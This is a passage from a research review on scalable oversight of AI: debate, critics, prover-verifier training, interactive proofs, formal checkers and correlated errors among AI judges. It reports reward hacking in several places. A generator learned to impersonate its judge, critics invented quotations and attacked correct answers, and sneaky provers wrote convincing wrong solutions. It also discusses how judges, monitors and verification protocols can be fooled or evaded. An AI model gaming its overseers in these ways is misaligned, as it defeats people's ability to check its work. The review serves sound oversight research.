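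Newer experiments suggest that people may benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements, read the arguments or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

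| Share of people choosing the true statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, so part of its gain may come from people who had guessed wrongly and then guessed again. Combining several people's votes after the debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another gave no further improvement.

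The AI judges in the same study gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how much debate helps people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found debate better than consultancy for all five types of judge it tested. In that study, people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, while AI judges told to adopt human personas reached up to 78.5%.

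### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Consultancy may be too weak a baseline for debate. A consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant usually tries to give the right one. A judge who hears both sides should do better than one who hears only one side, chosen at random, even if debate is not especially effective.

Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it believed, an arrangement similar to the one in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the text-only tasks where the judge saw everything, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. When a rival argued against the model's chosen answer, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. Compared with this fairer consultancy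 baseline, debate still lowered the miss rate but did not always improve overall accuracy.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using the judge's accuracy at all. If a judge believed everything a model said, the judge would usually be right today, because current models usually tell the truth. But the model would do just as well by lying. Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth:

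agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29, so honesty pays. (The judge still gives a lie a 60% chance of being true, so a positive score does not mean a low miss rate.)

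Their experiments used a version based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. At zero, lying is rewarded as much as telling the truth.

| Set-up | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The judge's score of 1.24 when working alone corresponds to an average probability of 81% on the right answer. When both debaters write at the same time, the scores correspond to about 85%. So debate improved on the judge working alone, but by much less than a comparison with consultancy suggests. Consultancy also did far worse than showing the judge a single argument. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was apparently easier to mislead when it could ask questions.

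The single-argument set-up, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, complicates Khan and colleagues' result. In this set-up, as in debate, the advantage of truth grew as the arguing models became more persuasive, but consultancy showed no consistent trend. Hearing only one side may therefore be less harmful than having a conversation with a model that has to defend that side. This is only a suggestion, because the experiment used just 100 school mathematics questions, one judge model and five arguing models.

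### Critics and false alarms

A critic examines the generator's answer and reports any flaws, or says that it found none, without having to defend an opposing answer. A model can be better at recognising a bad answer than at explaining what is wrong with it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tests both abilities by using each to select answers. The researchers drew several answers and kept either the one that a model rated least likely to be flawed or the one with the least severe written criticism, then compared each choice with the average quality of a single answer. If selecting by rating gives better answers than selecting by criticism, the model seems to notice flaws that it cannot put into words. On some simple tasks, such as addition, selecting by criticism worked better, but it had an unfair advantage because people had checked whether the criticisms were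 valid.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the same research found that larger models' answers are harder to criticise and that larger models are better critics. If only the generator grows, the critic will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, but it might keep up if it grows too.

False alarms, such as the nonexistent bugs that OpenAI's code critics sometimes reported, become a bigger problem as the generator improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 10% of sound ones. If 40 of every 100 programs are faulty, about 84% of its warnings are correct. If a better generator gets only 5 in 100 wrong, about 30% of the warnings are correct, even though the critic's error rates haven't changed. A reviewer who has checked several false warnings may start ignoring all of them, including the correct ones.

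Elasky and colleagues tested critics on programming and logic puzzles. A stronger model acted as both generator and critic, and a weaker model judged. The critic could agree with the answer. With three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic lowered the judge's miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with showing the judge only the generator's defence, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. The critic made no difference with the other two pairs.

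In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B as judge, the critic's opinion largely replaced the judge's own checking, which appeared in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one.

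When the capability gap is wide, the critic has more to offer because it is as able as the generator, but the judge may be too weak to use it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later version of the work, Elasky and colleagues say that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of capability. The original paper had found that the judge's general capability did not explain the results, and five pairs are too few to settle the question.

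In the successful pairs, the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. Further rounds changed very few verdicts. Khan's and Kenton's teams also found that extra rounds did not help their AI judges.

### Training a generator against a critic

Training could change these results, because a model rewarded for winning arguments will look for weaknesses in the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had copies of a model practise against each other on questions about stories, and reported the improvement in its title. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, provide a more demanding test. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses an AI judge in place of people.)

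The generator was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash trained to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. In the two-party version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the generator model also learned to act as a critic, and the judge read its criticisms before deciding. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each could gain only at the other's expense.

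In the two-party loop, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The generator learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

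This is the most direct evidence that a third party can change how oversight responds to optimisation pressure. But the result depended on limiting criticisms to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge was biased towards, and won on almost every problem. The critic also learned to attack correct answers, even when instructed to confirm them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

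An extra round can limit this problem. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge with only a critic. A reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. Further rounds may therefore help more in training than with finished models, at least when the judge is weak.

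These were mathematics problems with known answers. A judge may find it harder to separate sound objections from rhetoric when nobody can look up the answer.

### Training solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Prover-verifier training encourages the generator, or prover, to support its solutions with reasoning that people or smaller models can check accurately, as Recchia and colleagues describe in *FindTheFlaws*. Kirchner and colleagues developed a version of this training in 2024. The verifier also sees solutions from a "sneaky" prover, which learns to write wrong solutions that look convincing, so it cannot safely accept a solution just because it is fluent.

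The small verifier influences the large model through the reward. Suppose the prover earns a point only if its solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. A terse style gives correct solutions 95% of the time, but the verifier can follow only half of them, so the prover earns 0.475 points on average. A plainer style is correct 85% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions, so the prover earns 0.765. Training will then favour the plainer style, which is easier for others to check but 10 percentage points less accurate. A stronger verifier would reduce this loss of accuracy by accepting more of the terse solutions, but the loss could increase if the prover grows and the verifier stays the same.

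Elasky and colleagues note that the method optimises for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. A solution can be easy to follow and still rest on a false assumption that the verifier shares.

### When both models make the same mistake

Debaters are often copies of one model, and copies tend to be wrong about the same things. Assigning them opposite sides ensures that one of them argues for the right answer, but not that it argues well. Debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025), so if both copies believe the wrong answer, the one defending it has the advantage.

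A critic that can choose which side to argue may endorse a wrong answer. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, and most of the critic's errors were endorsements of wrong answers. The judge had picked up the critic's skill but also its tendency to miss certain mistakes.

Two models might also cooperate to mislead the judge. Splitting a fixed reward between them, as in Kenton and colleagues' training, removes the obvious motive to do so. But it doesn't prevent them from making the same mistakes, and competition has drawbacks. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that opposing debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones, and that small errors by the judge can do disproportionate harm.

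Using different models may help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who began in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in only 8.6%. When the panel combined models from several companies, with different personas, minority judges gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%.

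## Checks that hold however capable the generator is

Mixing models from several companies may reduce shared mistakes, but nobody can say in advance how often a more capable generator would fool such a panel. Some checks have a proven upper limit on their miss rate that applies to every possible generator. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds described one such check for matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers.

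Suppose a generator outputs C as the product of A and B, each a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The overseer can instead toss a coin for each column of C, write the results as a list t of zeros and ones, and compare A × (B × t) with C × t, which takes about three million. If C is right, the two results always match. If C has a wrong entry, then whatever the other tosses are, at most one of the two possible tosses for that entry's column can make the results match, so the check misses the error at most half the time. Ten checks with fresh tosses all miss it at most once in 1,024 times, and together they take about 3% as many multiplications as repeating the calculation.

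This calculation doesn't depend on the generator's ability. It holds however a superhuman generator chooses C, provided the generator must hand over C before the overseer tosses the coins. The overseer doesn't need to know how the generator found C, so the answer is easy to verify even if the generator is completely opaque.

### What a weak verifier can check

Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s as interactive proofs. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. It is also sound, meaning that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false claim accepted except with a small, known probability. That probability caps the miss rate, however wide the capability gap becomes.

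The classical theorems describe which claims a verifier can check in a reasonable time. It can check one prover's answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. It can check even more with two provers that can't communicate, because it can compare their answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018 that a verifier judging a debate between two competing provers can check as much as it can with one prover.

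These theorems suggest that a rival adds nothing, but only for problems in which every step has an exact mathematical definition. The one-prover proof turns each step into an equation and tests the equations at random points. No such equation defines whether a contract clause is fair, so the verifier can only ask a person. The theory treats that person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) explains which results still hold when the verifier has to rely on an oracle.

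| Who answers the verifier | Name of the theorem | Still true with an oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| One prover | IP = PSPACE | No |
| Two separated provers | MIP = NEXP | No |
| Two competing provers | DEBATE = PSPACE | Yes |

Debate still works when the generator is highly capable because the two sides can narrow their disagreement to a single step, so a person has to judge only that step. With a single prover, there is no opponent to show the verifier which step is bad. If a contract is acceptable only when all 1,000 clauses are fair, and the prover hides one unfair clause, the verifier has to ask about nearly all of them to be confident of finding it. This is roughly why a protocol with only one prover cannot work for every question that depends on human judgement.

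### Local checks by a person

In most of this theory, the verifier is a program that never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put a person in that role. In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists everything this requires, such as that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organiser accepts the schedule if enough checks pass, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

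With J requirements and one conflict, a random check finds the conflict with probability 1/J. The chance that k independent checks all miss it is

(1 − 1/J)^k

For 100 requirements, 20 random checks miss the conflict 82% of the time, and 100 random checks miss it 37% of the time. Checking each requirement once would be certain to find it. Random checks are much more useful when a false claim has to break many requirements.

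| Violated requirements out of 100 | Random checks needed to miss them all less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 10 | 29 |

People also make mistakes when they compare records. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes a real check with probability at most

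q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Zhang and colleagues keep a running score that starts at 1. Each pass divides it by q̄, and a failure sets it to zero. The organiser accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim, so a δ of 5% requires a score of 20. For a false claim, the score can't rise on average, because the chance of falling to zero offsets the gain from passing. Since its average never exceeds 1, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. This limit holds whatever answers the model gives and however it adapts to earlier questions.

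True claims pay for this protection. If a is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives k checks is

(a × c)^k

With a and c both at 99%, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is 90% after five checks, 67% after 20 and 13% after 100. A review therefore needs enough checks to protect against false claims but few enough to let true ones through, and sometimes no number does both. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, a list of 100 requirements needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% target, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then practically zero.

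Following up suspicious answers makes this harder to guarantee. A model can influence which answers an organiser finds suspicious, so the proof counts only the random checks as evidence. If only a fifth of the questions are random, the same review needs 1,663 passed checks. Freivalds' test needs far fewer because each check catches at least half of all false claims. For a product of two tables with 20 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five checks keep false acceptances below 5% and rejections of true claims below 10%. With four checks, too many false claims are accepted, and with six, too many true claims are rejected. These results depend on figures for human reliability that Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

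The generator's capability can also affect c. The proof requires a value of c that holds for every answer the generator might give, including accurate records laid out so confusingly that the organiser misreads them. A success rate measured with today's models wouldn't establish such a value. People also give more capable models larger schedules, so each random check covers a smaller share of the requirements.

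The paper's simulations had mixed results and don't test its theorems, because they involved no people and one language model questioned another without the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones without any change. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5 on the same exam, accepted 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones. Free-form questioning by a weaker model can therefore let through a larger share of wrong answers than right ones when the questions are too hard for that model.

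### When a rival can point to the error

Debate doesn't need hundreds of random checks because the opposing debater points out where to look. But the original theorem allowed the honest debater unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the honest debater can win using only a little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with no computational limit.

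In one version, the first model writes out its whole working, the second names a step that it says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If there is an error, an honest second model will name it, and if there isn't, any step a dishonest one names will pass the check. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the working is. Debaters also have to answer some questions through separate copies of themselves that can't see the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

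Real people don't always agree, so another version uses probabilities. Suppose a model reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one because it has a clear flaw. The model has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If its rival objects, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if about 75% of them see the flaw. This method needs little human effort only if small changes in people's judgements can't add up to a large change in the conclusion.

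The theorem defines the right answer by people's judgements. If most programmers think that startswith() is secure, the debater who says so is the "honest" one, and the proof favours that debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debate can work when judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

Writing out every step also takes a lot of work. The debaters could instead split the working in half, let the rival choose the half that contains the error, and repeat, which takes only 20 rounds for a million steps. But this lets a dishonest debater hide an error. For example, the dishonest debater could claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but neither can find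 a factor, so the honest debater doesn't know which range to challenge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by changing the rival's job, so that a flaw neither side can find no longer helps the dishonest side. The rival, or estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The other debater, the prover, then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing none. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so its average gain is zero.

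With this protection, an honest prover needs a stable argument and loses if the only arguments for a true claim are fragile. An argument has stability ρ if errors that affect each part with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, since one error anywhere breaks it.

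Even with a stable argument, an honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρ^(d + 1) for an argument d levels deep, which is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and d is 3. The estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra part in a level, so each level can have only a few parts. Three of the current authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. The error came from the definition of stability.

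A developer would still have to show that trained models behave like the debaters in the proof. In a list of open problems, UK AISI notes that the prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which part to dispute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that training has to come close to a global equilibrium of the game and that human input has to reward correct answers reliably enough.

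### When one model is enough

Debate also depends on one of the two models arguing for the truth, which is hard to guarantee if the developer trusts neither. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore ask what a verifier can do with a single untrusted model. Their main answer applies to robust conclusions, meaning those that stay the same if a small share of the human judgements behind them changes.

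If changing up to 5% of the answers can't alter the conclusion, a false conclusion must rest on wrong answers to more than 5% of the questions, and 59 random checks have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Before the verifier picks its sample, the model has to commit to its full list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. Otherwise it could make up suitable answers after learning which ones would be checked. It also has to prove, by standard cryptographic methods, that the list leads to the claimed conclusion. The verifier then asks people the sampled questions.

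Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That helps with careless errors, but not with the contract that one unfair clause can ruin. However many people rate each of its 1,000 clauses, the verdict on one clause can be reversed by changing about half of the answers for that clause, which is 0.05% of all the answers. Their other protocol doesn't need the task to be robust, but it requires the source that the model consults to have a special algebraic structure, which a fixed database can have but human judgement probably doesn't.

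Using cryptography also means that the check holds only if the generator can't break the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues have a version without this limit, but it requires much more work from the verifier. Guan and colleagues found a version that requires less work, using a developer's ability to save and restore a model's state. The verifier asks for one answer, restores the model to the saved state, and asks for another. The restored model has no record of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to fit the first. This works even against a model with unlimited computation.

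In an experiment with simple image recognition, the verifier needed about 76 queries to check computations that would take up to 67 million queries to run directly. The chance of accepting a false result was at most one in a trillion. An image classifier stood in for human judgement, and the computations were designed to be robust, so the experiment shows that the protocol is efficient but not that real tasks are suitable for it. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, as an agent with access to the internet or a shared folder could.

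An overseer therefore doesn't always need a second AI, but each way of managing without one depends on something else.

| Protocol | Models | Main assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Two | One side is honest, and people could check every step | A wrong answer goes unchallenged |
| Prover-estimator debate | Two | The honest prover can find a stable argument | The verifier rejects a true claim |
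| Chen and colleagues' random checks | One | A few wrong judgements can't change the conclusion | A single hidden error gets through |
| Rewinding | One | As above, and the model keeps no memory after a rewind | The model adapts its answers to the questions |

### Proof assistants and engineering checkers

For some tasks, a program can check all of the work, so people don't have to rely on checking a sample. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The program checks the proof the same way whether a student or a superhuman model wrote it.

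Until recently, translating a proof into such a language was too slow for most uses. *Limits of Truth* (Pesce, 2026) recounts that in 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a team that spent about a decade formalising the proof, and a proof checker accepted it in 2014. *Limits of Truth* also reports that by 2026 a coding agent had formalised in Lean an AI-generated construction that settled an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

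Exact checking also removes the problem with repeated attempts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If a generator submits 20 wrong versions and each has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 64%. An overseer who expects this can make each review stricter, for example by running Freivalds' test with nine checks instead of five. A proof checker that accepts no invalid proofs needs no such adjustment, so a developer can allow a model any number of attempts.

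Engineering checkers cover less than a proof does, but they can still do work the generator can't do for itself. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models design beams, trusses and frames. One program calculated how far each structure would bend and how much stress it would bear, and another compared the results with limits in the building code. If a beam bent 21% too far, for example, the model received that figure with an instruction to make the beam deeper or use stronger material. The model could make up to ten repairs.

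| Set-up | Designs that met the code |
|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 56.8% |
| One agent with tools | 56.8% |
| Five agents, no feedback from the checker | 56.8% |
| Five agents, with feedback from the checker | 98.6% |

Adding agents made no difference without the feedback. Six of the 440 runs still failed. In all six, the frame's basic layout was wrong, and resizing its parts couldn't fix that. The system marked these runs as failures.

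Replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 left compliance at 100% on a smaller set of five cases. Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the checker rather than the model, but they describe this comparison as showing no detectable difference, not as proof that the model doesn't matter. The programs that guided the repairs also decided which designs passed, so the 98.6% figure doesn't measure safety. The team did test the calculations separately, and the results agreed with textbook solutions or an independent program to within 3%.

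The feedback also lowered the average minimum safety factor from 10.4 to 6.7, while the designs used about 6% less material. That is good engineering if the checker covers every important risk, but the lost strength might have protected against a risk the checker leaves out.

### The gap between the specification and the goal

The path function could be insecure even with a flawless proof about it. Suppose the formal statement is that the function opens a file only if its path begins with /safedir. The startswith() version satisfies this, so a proof checker would accept the proof, but users could still open files in /safedir-private. A better statement would require the file to be inside the directory after the computer has followed every symbolic link. Even that might not cover someone changing a link between the check and the file opening.

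The same gap exists in simpler checks. If the conference records list the wrong hours for Lee, a schedule can match them and still have a conflict. A language model might mistake the length of one span for the total length of a beam, then produce a design that meets every rule but is for the wrong structure. Luo and colleagues' system therefore has the user confirm a drawing with the dimensions, supports and loads before it calculates anything, so this step again depends on a person.

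Suppose a share g of specifications leave out something important, and the generator's output takes advantage of the omission with probability h. A perfect checker then still accepts bad outputs at a rate of

g × h

If g is 4% and h is 10%, this is 0.4% of outputs. Optimisation pressure can raise h, because a generator trained to pass with little effort will more often produce whatever the specification fails to forbid. In the worst case h reaches 100% and the rate rises to 4%, even though the checker has made no mistakes. *SpecBench* describes a gap of this kind, in which coding agents did nearly perfectly on visible tests and worse on hidden ones.

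Pesce argues that checking a proof works across any capability gap, but judging whether the specification is what people wanted does not. On this view, a model could eventually write and formalise a specification and prove that its work satisfies it, while the person approving the specification no longer understands what it requires. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it is too pessimistic about specifications that people wrote before the model began its work. Erdős stated his conjecture about 80 years before an AI-generated construction settled it, and engineers wrote the building code without help from the models that now have to follow it. A statement can also be far shorter than its proof, so a person may be able to study it closely even when they can't follow the proof.

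The danger is greater when the generator helps to write the specification, or when people have only a vague idea of what they want. People can test a specification without reading the proof, by listing cases it must rule out, much as they would test a program. For example, if they list a file in /safedir-private, they will find that the first statement about the path function allows it. This test only catches problems in the cases they think to list.

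## When a verifier is independent, and what it is predicted to change

Few tasks have a specification that a program can check, so developers often add a second model as a checker instead. Such checkers miss a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a test in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems. How much a second checker helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

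0.09 + 0.21r

At r = 0.6, that is 21.6%. More generally, if both checkers have a miss rate of m, the second catches this share of the errors that the first misses:

(1 − m) × (1 − r)

With a miss rate of 30%, the second checker removes 70% of the first one's misses if they are independent, but only 28% if r is 0.6. (An output has to pass both checkers here, so the second one also adds wrongful rejections. If each independently rejects 10% of correct outputs, together they reject 19%.)

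Correlation can also determine whether a second checker slows the rise in misses as generators improve. Suppose each checker's miss rate goes from 20% to 40%. With no correlation, the share that both miss goes from 4% to 16%, a rise of 12 percentage points instead of 20. But if the correlation goes from 0.3 to 0.6 at the same time, the share that both miss goes from 9% to 30%. The second checker still catches some errors, but the rise is about as steep as with one checker.

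### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

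k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For these nine judges, it gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's weak results are partly due to majority voting, which discards a correct answer if only one judge gives it. An overseer could instead investigate every objection, but this would mean more false alarms. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

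Exam questions leave less room for interpretation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

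Forecasting studies report a wide range of correlations between models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Some of that correlation comes from surprising events, which push every forecaster's error in the same direction. By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini in how far their answers deviated on 62 questions.

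These studies measured different kinds of error, and most did not involve reviewing anyone's work. But they give an idea of what a second checker might add if each checker missed 30% of errors and their misses were as correlated as the errors in these studies.

| Where the correlation comes from | r | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini, in *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 0.12 | 62% |
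| Kohli's nine judges | 0.39 | 43% |
| Copies of one model, in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 0.68 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 16% |

### Whether the similarity grows with capability

Kim's team also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The basic measure is

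similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. This is evidence about general ability rather than capacity, because the models differed in training as well as size.

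Similarity affects oversight because judges overrate models that resemble them. When Qwen2.5-72B marked answers without seeing the correct ones, it accepted 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, versus 51% for Llama). Across all nine judges tested, similarity predicted a higher score after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

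Models may also fail together because some questions are hard, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose half of all errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and each of two checkers misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each then misses 30% overall. Even if the checkers are independent within each half, both miss 13% of errors, compared with the 9% expected if they were independent overall. Ignoring difficulty, this gives a correlation of 0.19. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in data from the same two leaderboards, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

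But their method infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the analysis will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. On the larger leaderboard, the models clustered more by developer and family than by their strengths in particular subjects, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity there is real. Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring difficulty from how much people disagreed. On the main dataset, difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. That isn't decisive either, because models may find different things hard than people do.

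The reason two checkers miss the same hard errors doesn't change how many get through, but it matters when choosing a remedy. If similar training has given two models the same blind spot, a model with different training could help. If an error is simply hard to see by reading, the overseer needs another kind of evidence. In *HALLMARK* (2026), two language models missed the same thirty made-up citations, and the paper suggests looking such citations up in a database instead. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a procedure that estimates when a panel's agreement is unreliable and sends the riskiest acceptances to a check against evidence. Agreement alone doesn't show why models agree. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that they may do so because each reasoned independently, because they all saw the test during training, or because their training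 was similar.

A strong model from another developer may be the best available checker, because its greater ability can outweigh its greater similarity to the model it checks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They calculated how much more accurate a model would become if it kept answering until a verifier accepted an answer. The gain was largest when the verifier came from a different family and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

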